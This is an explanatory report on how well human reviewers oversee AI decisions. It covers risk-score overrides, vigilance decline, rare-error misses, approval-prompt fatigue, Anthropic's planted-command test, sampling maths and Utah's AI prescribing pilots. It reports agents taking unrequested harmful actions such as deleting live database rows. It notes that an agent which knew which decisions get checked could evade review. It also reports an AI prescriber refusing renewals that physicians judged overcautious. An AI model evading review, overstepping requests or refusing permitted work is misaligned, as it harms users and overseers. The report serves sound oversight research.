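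Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The term fits the low rate of agreement but doesn't cover the more important failure, which is that people didn't discount the biased AI's advice more than the fair AI's. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination.

The incentives may have made things worse. In the researchers' tests, the biased models were about 91 to 92 percent accurate, compared with 85 percent for the fair ones, and nobody earned anything for being fair. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A company that wants its reviewers to stop discrimination should probably tell them this is part of the job and reward them for it.

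### Judges who override risk scores

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied court records from 37,855 bail cases handled by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain, or 18 percent overall.

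Judges who release fewer people will see less misconduct even if they are bad at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80 percent it rated safest. Holding the release rate fixed isolates the judge's ability to tell risky defendants from safe ones.

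Another difficulty was that nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But cases reached judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar groups of defendants. Angelova and colleagues used the way misconduct changed as judges released more of these defendants to estimate what would happen if judges released them all.

One study found that judges' overrides of an algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than chance. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm.

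The successful judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. They were no more cautious or experienced, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money problems, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people in other cases, without any detectable reduction in misconduct.

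This evidence is limited because an arrest isn't proof of a crime, and because the comparison assumes that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct while releasing most people, as the law required. Angelova and colleagues tested several other definitions of misconduct and got similar results. Even with tens of thousands of cases, their estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to show which ones were good. A retailer trying to rank its reviewers on 10 errors a day would have the same trouble.

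Putting more pressure on judges doesn't seem to help. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova and colleagues (2024) found that judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. The judges had apparently become more willing to detain defendants without getting better at identifying which ones would commit misconduct.

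### When people catch the AI's mistakes

The best-known evidence for human review comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the call workers at its child-welfare hotline a tool that scored the risk in each call from 1 to 20. The workers decided which calls to investigate, but the tool marked an investigation as mandatory for the highest scores, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

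The county later discovered that the tool had been calculating some scores from wrong data, often because a database query had wrongly returned zero. To find out whether workers had noticed, De-Arteaga and colleagues analyzed 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction and recalculated the scores that workers should have seen.

Workers took the tool into account but didn't follow it blindly. Among calls that deserved a mandatory flag, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent once the tool was in use. But among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and only around 30 percent of the others. The results suggest they were right to treat these calls differently. More than half of the underscored calls they investigated in this range led the county to provide services to the family, compared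 with 15 percent of the other calls they investigated.

Workers did less well when a score was too high. They investigated 57 percent of the calls where a mandatory flag was a mistake, compared with 66 percent of all calls with a mandatory flag, so they were only slightly better than chance at overriding the wrong flags. At lower scores, they showed no clear sign of noticing when a score was too high.

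The study mainly compares workers' decisions with the corrected score, not with what happened to the child, so a worker who matched the score agreed with a working version of the tool but wasn't necessarily right. De-Arteaga and colleagues also couldn't test why the workers did well, but offer some plausible reasons. The workers heard the call and could open the county's records, where the correct data was still available. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and workers hired later might not have that skill.

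### Who is better at the task

People and AI can also do better together than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, describe a pair of experiments with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photos | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

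People were better than the AI at classifying images of birds, and the two together did better than either alone. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were barely better than chance, and the AI did worse with their involvement than on its own. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI.

The same pattern appeared in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Effects are given in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The combination did better than people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

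Some arithmetic helps explain the loss. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview for general readers, gives the example of an AI that diagnoses 90 percent of patients correctly and doctors who are right 80 percent of the time. Suppose each diagnosis is a yes or a no, and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Out of 100 patients, the doctor will disagree with the AI about 26, and will be right about 8 of those while the AI is right about 18. If the doctor overrides the AI at every disagreement, accuracy falls from 90 to 80 percent. To improve on the AI, the doctor has to override it mostly in the 8 cases where the doctor is right. That requires knowing when their own judgment is better, which is harder than making the diagnosis.

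A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still be useful. The refund reviewer misses 4 errors and wrongly rejects 10 correct decisions, which makes 14 mistakes to the agent's 10. But with the costs assumed above, the reviewer's mistakes cost the retailer $260, while the agent's would cost $400.

The experiments may also have underestimated people's judgment because they gave participants little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most didn't tell participants whether their decisions had been right. People and AI together did somewhat better in the papers that did, although the evidence is tentative. AI explanations were associated with gains in joint performance when participants also got feedback, and with losses when they didn't. A refund reviewer usually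 gets no such feedback, since few customers report being overpaid.

These results all come from old systems, so none of them measures how well people review the agents of 2026. The meta-analysis covers studies only up to mid-2023, the courts and the hotline used simple risk scores, and even Benk and Miller's 2026 experiment used GPT-4. If the pattern in the meta-analysis holds, reviewing will get harder as models improve, because the AI will outperform the reviewer on more tasks.

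Information that the AI lacks can still help a weaker reviewer. The call workers had correct records that the faulty tool had misread. The students had only a short profile, and Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their professionals the same facts about each applicant as the AI. Extra information isn't enough, though, since all the judges had some and most of them used it badly. Part of the difference between the judges and the call workers may be that a judge has to predict what a person will do, while a call worker can look up a wrong entry in a database.

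Refunds are mostly of the second kind. The $25 price is a fact, and a reviewer who sees it beside the $40 can spot the mistake without being better than the agent at handling refunds in general. But the agent can read the order database too, and a better agent would stop making that mistake. The reviewer would then be most useful for knowing what isn't in the database, such as a phone call in which the customer agreed to a replacement, or a warning from the warehouse that a batch of kettles had arrived cracked.

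## What happens when every decision is checked

A reviewer who has heard about the cracked kettles can use that knowledge only on refunds they see. *Full checking* sends every refund to a reviewer, so coverage is 100 percent, and the agent pays nobody until a person approves.

### The case for checking everything

Checking every refund is the only review that can stop all the wrong ones before the money is sent. With c at 1, the number of errors that get through is N × p × (1 − d), which a perfect reviewer (d = 1) would reduce to zero. If that reviewer checked only a random tenth of the refunds, 9 of the day's 10 errors would still go out on average, and better screens or training couldn't change that.

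Checking every decision also means that nobody has to predict where the errors will be. A company that reviews only refunds above $50 assumes that its expensive mistakes are above $50. If the agent began paying $45 to people who had never bought anything, no reviewer would see it. Fraudsters would also look for the limit and, once they found it, claim $49. When every refund is reviewed, they have no such limit to exploit.

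The argument for checking every decision in advance is strongest where one bad action could do irreparable damage. A retailer can survive a few wrong refunds, so it could find them afterwards and correct the agent. But it would need to stop the agent from deleting customer records before it happened. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, the maintainer could refuse the AI agent's harmful code because the code was still waiting for approval.

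But the benefit depends on the detection rate staying steady. If the reviewer catches 6 errors in 10 when fresh and far fewer after several hundred refunds, full checking will stop far fewer errors than the formula predicts. Research on radar operators, medical screening and computer warnings gives several reasons to expect such a decline.

### Attention fades

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar. In one of his laboratory tests, people watched a clock-like device for an occasional double step by its pointer. Mackworth found that performance dropped clearly after the first half hour, whether people were watching or listening for the signal. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed.

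A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on how well people were doing could reduce or remove the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive, as a manager might after a reviewer misses refund errors, had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes made the decline much smaller.

Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but researchers still disagree about its cause. People might get worse at telling targets from everything else (lower sensitivity), become more reluctant to report a target (a higher threshold), or stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate conclude that the threshold often rises. A fall in sensitivity is harder to establish, because people in these experiments rarely report a target that isn't there, so their false alarm rate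 can't drop much further. When they become more reluctant to report anything, only their detection rate falls, which lowers their calculated sensitivity even if their actual sensitivity hasn't changed.

One explanation for the rising threshold is that people expect too many targets at first, then lower their estimate. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this. Klein and Feltmate also quote a study of inspection work in which the same adjustment could explain a substantial fall in correct detections within a single session. A refund reviewer who starts the day expecting one refund in 20 to be wrong, and learns during the morning that the rate is closer to one in 100, will probably refuse fewer refunds in the afternoon.

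The problem may be smaller in a refund queue than in these experiments. In many of them the signal is brief, so a person who looks away misses it for good, whereas a refund stays on screen until the reviewer clicks.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can look at each image for as long as they like. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer in laboratory searches can raise the share people miss from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent.

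Breast cancer screening is a useful test of this outside the laboratory because radiologists read every image and very few show cancer. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old cases, half of which showed cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer remained rare, at about 1 percent of everything the radiologists read. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half of the images showed cancer.

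The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found 7 of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those tumors were visible to someone who expected to see one. The false alarm rate was 20 percent in the clinic and 27 percent in the laboratory, although that difference could be due to chance. By the formula used for the refund reviewer, the threshold was about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the laboratory. Estimated sensitivity was also lower in the clinic (1.4 against 1.8), but 50 cancers are too few to support a firm conclusion about that difference.

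The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made the readers less careful, but the readers still missed fewer cancers.

Airport security also checks everything, and screeners do even worse in some tests. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95 percent for baggage screeners. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players search bags for banned items, to compare how often an item appeared with how often players found it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players had a 92 percent success rate for items that appeared more than 1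 percent of the time, but a 27 percent success rate for 30 items that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

This matters for refunds because any one kind of error is rarer than errors as a whole. With 1,000 refunds a day, a mistake that happens once a day affects 0.1 percent of them. The reviewer might become good at spotting forgotten sale prices, which come up several times a day, and still miss the one refund that goes to the wrong person's card.

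Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds rose a great deal, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Sensitivity didn't change reliably. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which suggests the true average is lower. Few experiments used targets as rare as the refund agent's errors. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

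This behavior is partly sensible, as the cost calculation for refunds showed. It is much less sensible when a miss is as harmful as a missed cancer, yet the radiologists' threshold still rose.

It isn't clear what a company should do about this shift. Feedback after every decision made it larger, probably because nearly all feedback confirms that nothing was wrong. Some experiments without feedback found no shift, and people sorting items into categories sometimes began to count milder and milder cases as targets. A refund reviewer rarely hears about mistakes, which could offer some protection. But feedback also reduced the decline in attention that Mackworth found, and people seem to need it to learn when an AI is wrong. Feedback that focuses on misses may work better than a running score. In one mammography experiment, exaggerating the number of missed cancers reversed the usual effect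 and made readers too suspicious.

Other remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences* describes seven attempts, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Only one improved detection. It inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in 2026, still describes the problem as particularly stubborn.

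### Prompts become familiar

People who repeatedly see the same kind of message respond to it less, an effect psychologists call habituation. Approval prompts are likely to cause it because they always look much the same and the actions they cover are nearly always harmless.

Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026), a vendor's guide, cites two findings from research on warnings. Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of 25.4 million browser warnings found that Chrome users clicked through 70.2 percent of those about a website's secure connection. A 2020 review reported that attention starts to decay after only two or three exposures. The click-through rate is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, since a person who knows the website may read the warning and sensibly go ahead.

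Approval fatigue probably has all of these causes. By the afternoon, the refund reviewer has been working for hours, has learned that errors are rare, and has seen hundreds of identical screens. A company that measures only missed errors won't know which of these caused them, and the remedies differ. Breaks should help with tiredness, but the reviewer will still expect errors to be rare.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a slower decline, in which people who rely on automation for a long time lose the skills they need to judge its work. A short break does not restore those skills.

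### A planted command for 1,053 people

The most direct test of full checking for AI agents comes from Anthropic, whose agent Claude Code writes software on a user's computer. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user's permission before it runs commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The company hired them through a research vendor, and they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew only that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what.

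Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers refused, which is a detection rate of 13.6 percent. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the *automated reviewer* in its "auto mode", a separate classifier that allows or blocks actions in a person's place. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. Anthropic reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

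| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both a person and the automated reviewer, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, 6 more than the automated reviewer alone.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

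If the refund reviewer performed like the average tester, d would be 0.136. Even checking every refund, the reviewer would stop only 1.4 of the day's 10 errors and approve the other 8.6.

The fall in detection during a session makes this worse. With a new refund every 36 seconds, the reviewer reaches the fiftieth after half an hour and still has 950 to go. If they caught 17 percent of the errors in the first 50 refunds and 5 percent after that, about 9.4 errors a day would get through. The same number would get through if the reviewer checked a random tenth of the refunds and caught 60 percent of the errors in them. The company would be paying for more than eight hours of tired checking that caught no more errors than 50 minutes of careful checking. It is uncertain, though, whether anyone could keep up a rate of 60 percent for those 50 minutes, since errors would be just as rare.

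### How far to trust the result

The 13.6 percent figure may not apply to other workplaces. Some testers may have noticed a command that wipes a folder and not cared, because the test environment held none of their own work. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, which made them easier to spot than a $40 refund for a $25 kettle.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether some people are reliably good at spotting them, and the fall from 17 to 5 percent compares different people. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to get through 50 prompts before the dangerous one appeared, some of the fall would reflect who they were rather than how tired they had become. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the planted command would appear.

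Anthropic also gives no false rejection rate for either side of the experiment, so we can't judge from the 89 percent how well the automated reviewer tells dangerous commands from safe ones. And Anthropic was testing its own product, which it was about to make the default and which customers can leave running longer when it interrupts them less.

Low stakes alone probably don't explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure, making 409,000 decisions in more than 40,000 runs. These players had nothing to lose either, but they caught about two thirds of the threats. Unlike Anthropic's testers, they knew they were looking for threats, and about 34 percent of the commands were threats. Expecting a threat seems to make a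 large difference, which fits the research on rare targets, although the two groups and their tasks differed.

But players in the game still missed a third of the threats, even though they were on the alert. While 35.2 percent of them caught every threat, only 20.8 percent did so without blocking more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7 percent approved every command.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for harm. It found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is more realistic than the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. Together, the two comparisons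 make it likely that ordinary users catch fewer dangerous commands than the automated reviewer. They don't show how a trained reviewer with a good screen and regular breaks would do.

### What users do with their prompts

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex, but a high approval rate isn't enough to show that, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of refunds if 1 percent were wrong. We can't tell whether people review carefully or click by reflex without knowing how many bad requests they refuse, and the planted commands are much better evidence of that.

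The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a task. A rejected plan may only mean that the user would prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. Still, the rejections suggest that people engage when the agent asks about something they have an opinion on. A plan describes in plain language what the agent is going to do, and users see one plan where they might see fifty command prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

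Many users have also reduced how often the agent asks. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a *standing rule* for Bash shell commands, which permits a whole class of actions in advance. That share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counts 5 percent of these rules that allow any shell command and another 43 percent that allow programs such as Python to run freely, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can do almost anything a shell command can.

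Some users turn approval prompts off. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with prompts off.

Even if a product asks people to approve every action, they may not check every action. Frequent prompts lower d because people stop reading them, and lower c because people turn them off. A retailer could prevent its reviewer from changing the settings, but the reviewer could still approve actions without looking at them.

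### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users are more likely to let an AI agent work without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 percent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. A turn is the stretch from when Claude Code starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets the difference as a change in how people supervise as they learn. Beginners approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt. With experience, they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which in the terms used for weapons is a move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop."

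That is plausible, but the data also fit less reassuring explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more input whether or not anyone is watching for danger. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), followed by interruptions because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but people also interrupt an agent because they are impatient. Nine percent of turns ended in an interruption, and the study can't show how many of the other 91 percent contained a mistake that someone should have stopped.

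People also seem to supervise less as tasks get harder. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Both numbers are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes mistakenly recorded human involvement. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

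Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells the agents that such a rule would slow down, and its February data cover how people supervise agents but not whether they prevent harm. Anthropic's August experiment supports the argument better because it measured what the approvals caught.

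Even so, watching and interrupting can't always replace approval. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it and compare versions before releasing it. A developer who interrupts a minute late can usually go back to the previous version, but if someone stops the refund agent a minute late, the customer already has the money.

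## What checking only a sample can and cannot show

Review can stop a particular wrong refund, and it can show the retailer how often the agent gets refunds wrong. Checking a random sample does little to stop particular wrong refunds, but it works well for estimating how often they happen.

A reviewer who checks a random tenth of the day's refunds before payment stops only about one error every two days. If the retailer grew to a million refunds a day and the reviewer still checked 100, they would stop no more errors than before, while the agent made 10,000 a day, because prevention depends on the share of decisions that a person checks. But the company would learn as much about the agent's error rate from those 100 checks as it did before, since the precision of that estimate depends mainly on the number of checks.

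### How much 100 checks reveal

Suppose a share p of decisions is wrong and the reviewer picks n of them at random. Each pick has a 1 − p chance of being sound, so the chance that the sample includes at least one error is

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

When 1 refund in 100 is wrong, a sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance of including an error. So on more than a third of days, the sample contains no errors even though the agent has made its usual 10. If only 1 decision in 10,000 is wrong, the chance that the sample includes an error falls to 1 percent.

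A company that has just had a clean sample wants to know how bad the agent could still be. The usual answer is the error rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly

**95 percent upper limit after n clean checks = 3 ÷ n**

After 100 clean checks, the limit is 3 percent, or 30 wrong refunds a day. To lower the limit to 1 in 1,000, the retailer needs 3,000 clean checks, which takes a month at 100 a day. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes 300 days.

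A small sample gives an imprecise estimate of the error rate even when it includes errors. One error in 100 checks is consistent with a true rate from 0.03 to 5.4 percent. With 30 errors in 3,000 checks, the range narrows to about 0.6 to 1.4 percent.

All of this assumes that the agent stays the same while the checks add up. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record of the evidence that a bank's agent is reliable. Under the proposal, a new model, a new tool or wider access can void the record or narrow what it covers. If the retailer switches to a new model on day 20, it can't simply add the first 19 days of clean checks to the next 11.

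### When the reviewer misses errors

The formulas also assume that the reviewer recognizes every error in the sample. If the reviewer recognizes only a share d of the errors, the chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − p × d)^n, and the upper limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × d).

| Detection rate | Chance that 100 checks find an error, if 1 refund in 100 is wrong | Upper limit after 100 clean checks |
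|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 45% | 5% |
| 0.136, as in Anthropic's experiment | 13% | 22% |

If the reviewer is as inattentive as Anthropic's average tester, 100 checks that find no errors can't rule out that the agent gets a fifth of its refunds wrong.

False rejections, by contrast, make the measured error rate too high. In 1,000 checks, the refund reviewer refuses 16 times, and 10 of those refusals are mistakes. A manager who counted every refusal as an agent error would put the error rate at 1.6 percent instead of 1 percent. A second person could go through the 16 and remove those 10, but the remaining 6 would give a rate of 0.6 percent, which is too low because the reviewer missed 4 errors. Dividing 0.6 percent by the detection rate of 0.6 gives the correct 1 percent, but the company can only do this if it knows the detection rate.

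### Seeded tests

The refund records don't show the detection rate. They list 16 refusals and 984 approvals, and the 4 missed errors look like the other approvals. A second reviewer would have to recheck about 250 approvals to come across one of them, and might miss it too.

A *seeded test* avoids this by mixing known errors into the queue. The established example is airport screening, where software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, a method called threat image projection. After the screener responds, or fails to, the software shows them that the weapon was fake. The airport knows how many weapons it inserted, so it can calculate the share each screener finds. Airports also send undercover testers through the checkpoint with hidden items, which tests the bag search and the body scan as well. Anthropic's planted commands and the old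 mammograms that Evans and colleagues added to radiologists' normal work were seeded tests too.

The retailer could add five false refunds a day, such as $40 for a kettle that cost $25. The software would have to block these payments even if the reviewer approved them. After 20 days the reviewer would have seen 100 false refunds, and if they refused 60, the company could estimate the detection rate at 60 percent, give or take 10 points. The five from a single day would be too few for a useful estimate.

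Adding more seeds each day would give a faster estimate of the share of errors the reviewer catches, but it would probably also raise that share, because people find more errors when errors are common. A reviewer who sees 50 seeds a day on top of the 10 real errors will probably be more alert than one who sees only the 10. The seeds also have to look like the agent's real mistakes. If every false refund goes to a customer with an odd name, the reviewer will learn to spot the names. Spreading the seeds over the day would show whether the reviewer finds fewer in the afternoon.

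The biggest weakness of seeded tests is that they include only errors that someone thought of. A reviewer may catch 90 percent of forgotten sale prices but miss every instance of a mistake the company never imagined.

### Which decisions to sample

In a *simple random sample*, every refund has the same chance of being selected. This makes the result easy to interpret, but the reviewer spends most of their time on the most common kinds of refund.

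A *stratified sample* divides the refunds into groups and draws at random from each. Suppose 100 of the day's refunds are above $50 and contain 5 of the 10 errors, while the other 900 contain the other 5. A simple random sample of 100 would include about 10 large refunds and one error on average. If the reviewer instead checks 50 large and 50 small refunds, the sample will include 2.8 errors on average in the same reviewing time. If the check happens before payment, it stops 1.7 errors a day instead of 0.6.

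To estimate the agent's error rate from this sample, the company has to scale each group's errors up to the size of the whole group. The reviewer checked half of the large refunds, so each error there counts as 2, and an error among the small refunds counts as 18. Without this adjustment, the 2.8 errors in 100 checks would make the agent's error rate look nearly three times as high as it is.

Stratifying also helps with groups that a random sample would barely include. In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can renew that class alone. If physicians find no errors in those 250, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.2 percent for each class. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine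 with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the safeguard as real-time review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. If that means 250 patients in total, the average is little more than one patient per drug, and physicians could easily miss a fault that affected only one drug.

A *risk-weighted sample* gives riskier decisions a higher chance of selection. A $500 refund might have a 50 percent chance and a $20 refund a 2 percent chance. When the reviewer finds an error, the company counts it as 1 divided by that chance, so an error in the $500 refund counts as 2 and an error in the $20 refund counts as 50. Every refund should have some chance of selection, or the company would never learn about errors where it didn't expect any. The next section discusses how to score risk.

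Any sample should include cases where the AI did nothing. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI declined to renew in 28 percent of cases, and that physicians thought 31 percent of those decisions were too cautious. A company that sampled only renewals would have missed all of these refusals. The retailer would similarly need to look at customers the agent turned down, since they never appear in a queue of proposed payments.

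Random selection also protects against people who try to avoid review. Suppose a fraudster makes 20 false claims and the reviewer checks a random tenth of refunds before payment. With a detection rate of 0.6, the reviewer has a 71 percent chance of refusing at least one of the false claims. If the company always checks the first 100 refunds of the day, the fraudster can avoid review by submitting claims later. The same problem would arise with an agent that could tell which of its decisions a person was going to check.

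A predictable sample can mislead the company even if nobody is cheating. The first refunds of the morning may come mostly from messages that arrived overnight, and the agent may handle those better or worse than the rest.

### When checking afterwards is enough

A reviewer can measure the error rate about as well by checking the sample after payment as before it. Checking afterwards doesn't keep customers waiting, and it may let the reviewer see what happened next, such as a complaint. However, it is too late to stop the wrong payments in the sample, so the company benefits only if it can undo the harm or keep it from happening again.

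An agent can make many wrong refunds before a sample reveals the problem. Each wrong refund has a c × d chance of being in the sample and being recognized, which is 6 percent for a random tenth and a detection rate of 0.6. On average, the agent will make about 17 errors by the time the reviewer catches one, and the company has to allow for 49 to be 95 percent sure of catching at least one. These figures are the same for common and rare errors.

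Forty-nine wrong refunds of $40 cost just under $2,000 and take about five days to accumulate. The retailer can absorb that loss, even though it may never get the money back. If the agent occasionally deleted a customer's records, no company would accept 49 deletions before finding out. If it did so once in 10,000 decisions, reaching 49 would take more than a year. Rare, irreversible harms therefore need a check before the action, or a limit that makes the action impossible. For small, frequent harms that the company can reverse or absorb, a sample is usually enough, though whether it is worth paying for depends on a later cost comparison.

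Sampling works particularly well when an agent suddenly gets worse. Suppose an update raises its error rate from 1 to 5 percent, and the retailer investigates whenever the reviewer finds three or more errors in a day's sample of 100. Before the update, this would happen by chance about once in 44 days. Afterwards, the chance is 58 percent on the first day and 82 percent by the end of the second. The agent would issue about 100 wrong refunds over those two days, but the company could then go back to the old version. If the reviewer looked at the samples only once a week, the agent could make 350 errors before anyone noticed.

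### Utah's acne prescriptions

Since October 5, 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health has been prescribing acne treatments to patients in Utah, under a one-year pilot that combines full checking with sampling. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives more detail from the company's announcement:

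1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

The table shows what each stage could reveal if the physicians recognized every error. It assumes one prescription per patient and that the second stage runs from the 101st patient to the 500th. (KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that, according to Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would make little difference.) The third stage depends on how many patients sign up, so the figure of 1,000 prescriptions a month is invented.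 Nolla says the first two stages will take at least 12 weeks, which leaves about nine months for the third.

| Stage | Checks | Chance of seeing an error if 1 in 100 is wrong | If 1 in 1,000 is wrong | If 1 in 10,000 is wrong | Upper limit if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| Second | 400 | 98% | 33% | 4% | 0.75% |
| Third, one month | 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% | 3% |
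| Third, nine months | 900 | More than 99% | 59% | 9% | 0.33% |

Only the first stage can reliably stop a bad prescription before it reaches a patient. It measures the error rate poorly, because 100 prescriptions without errors can't rule out an error rate of 3 percent. In the second stage, a physician still reviews every prescription, but up to a week late, so the review mainly serves to measure the error rate. If the first 500 prescriptions had no errors, the upper limit on that rate would be 0.6 percent, or 1 patient in 167. In the third stage, a month of sampling would provide no more information than the first stage did.

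Physicians will miss some errors too. The two in the first stage see the same photos and questionnaire, so they will probably miss many of the same errors. If each caught 60 percent, together they would probably catch less than the 84 percent expected from independent misses. If the single physician in the second stage also caught 60 percent, the upper limit on the error rate after 400 clean checks would be 1.25 percent instead of 0.75 percent. The state could measure the actual detection rate by adding to the queue prescriptions that the patient's history rules out.

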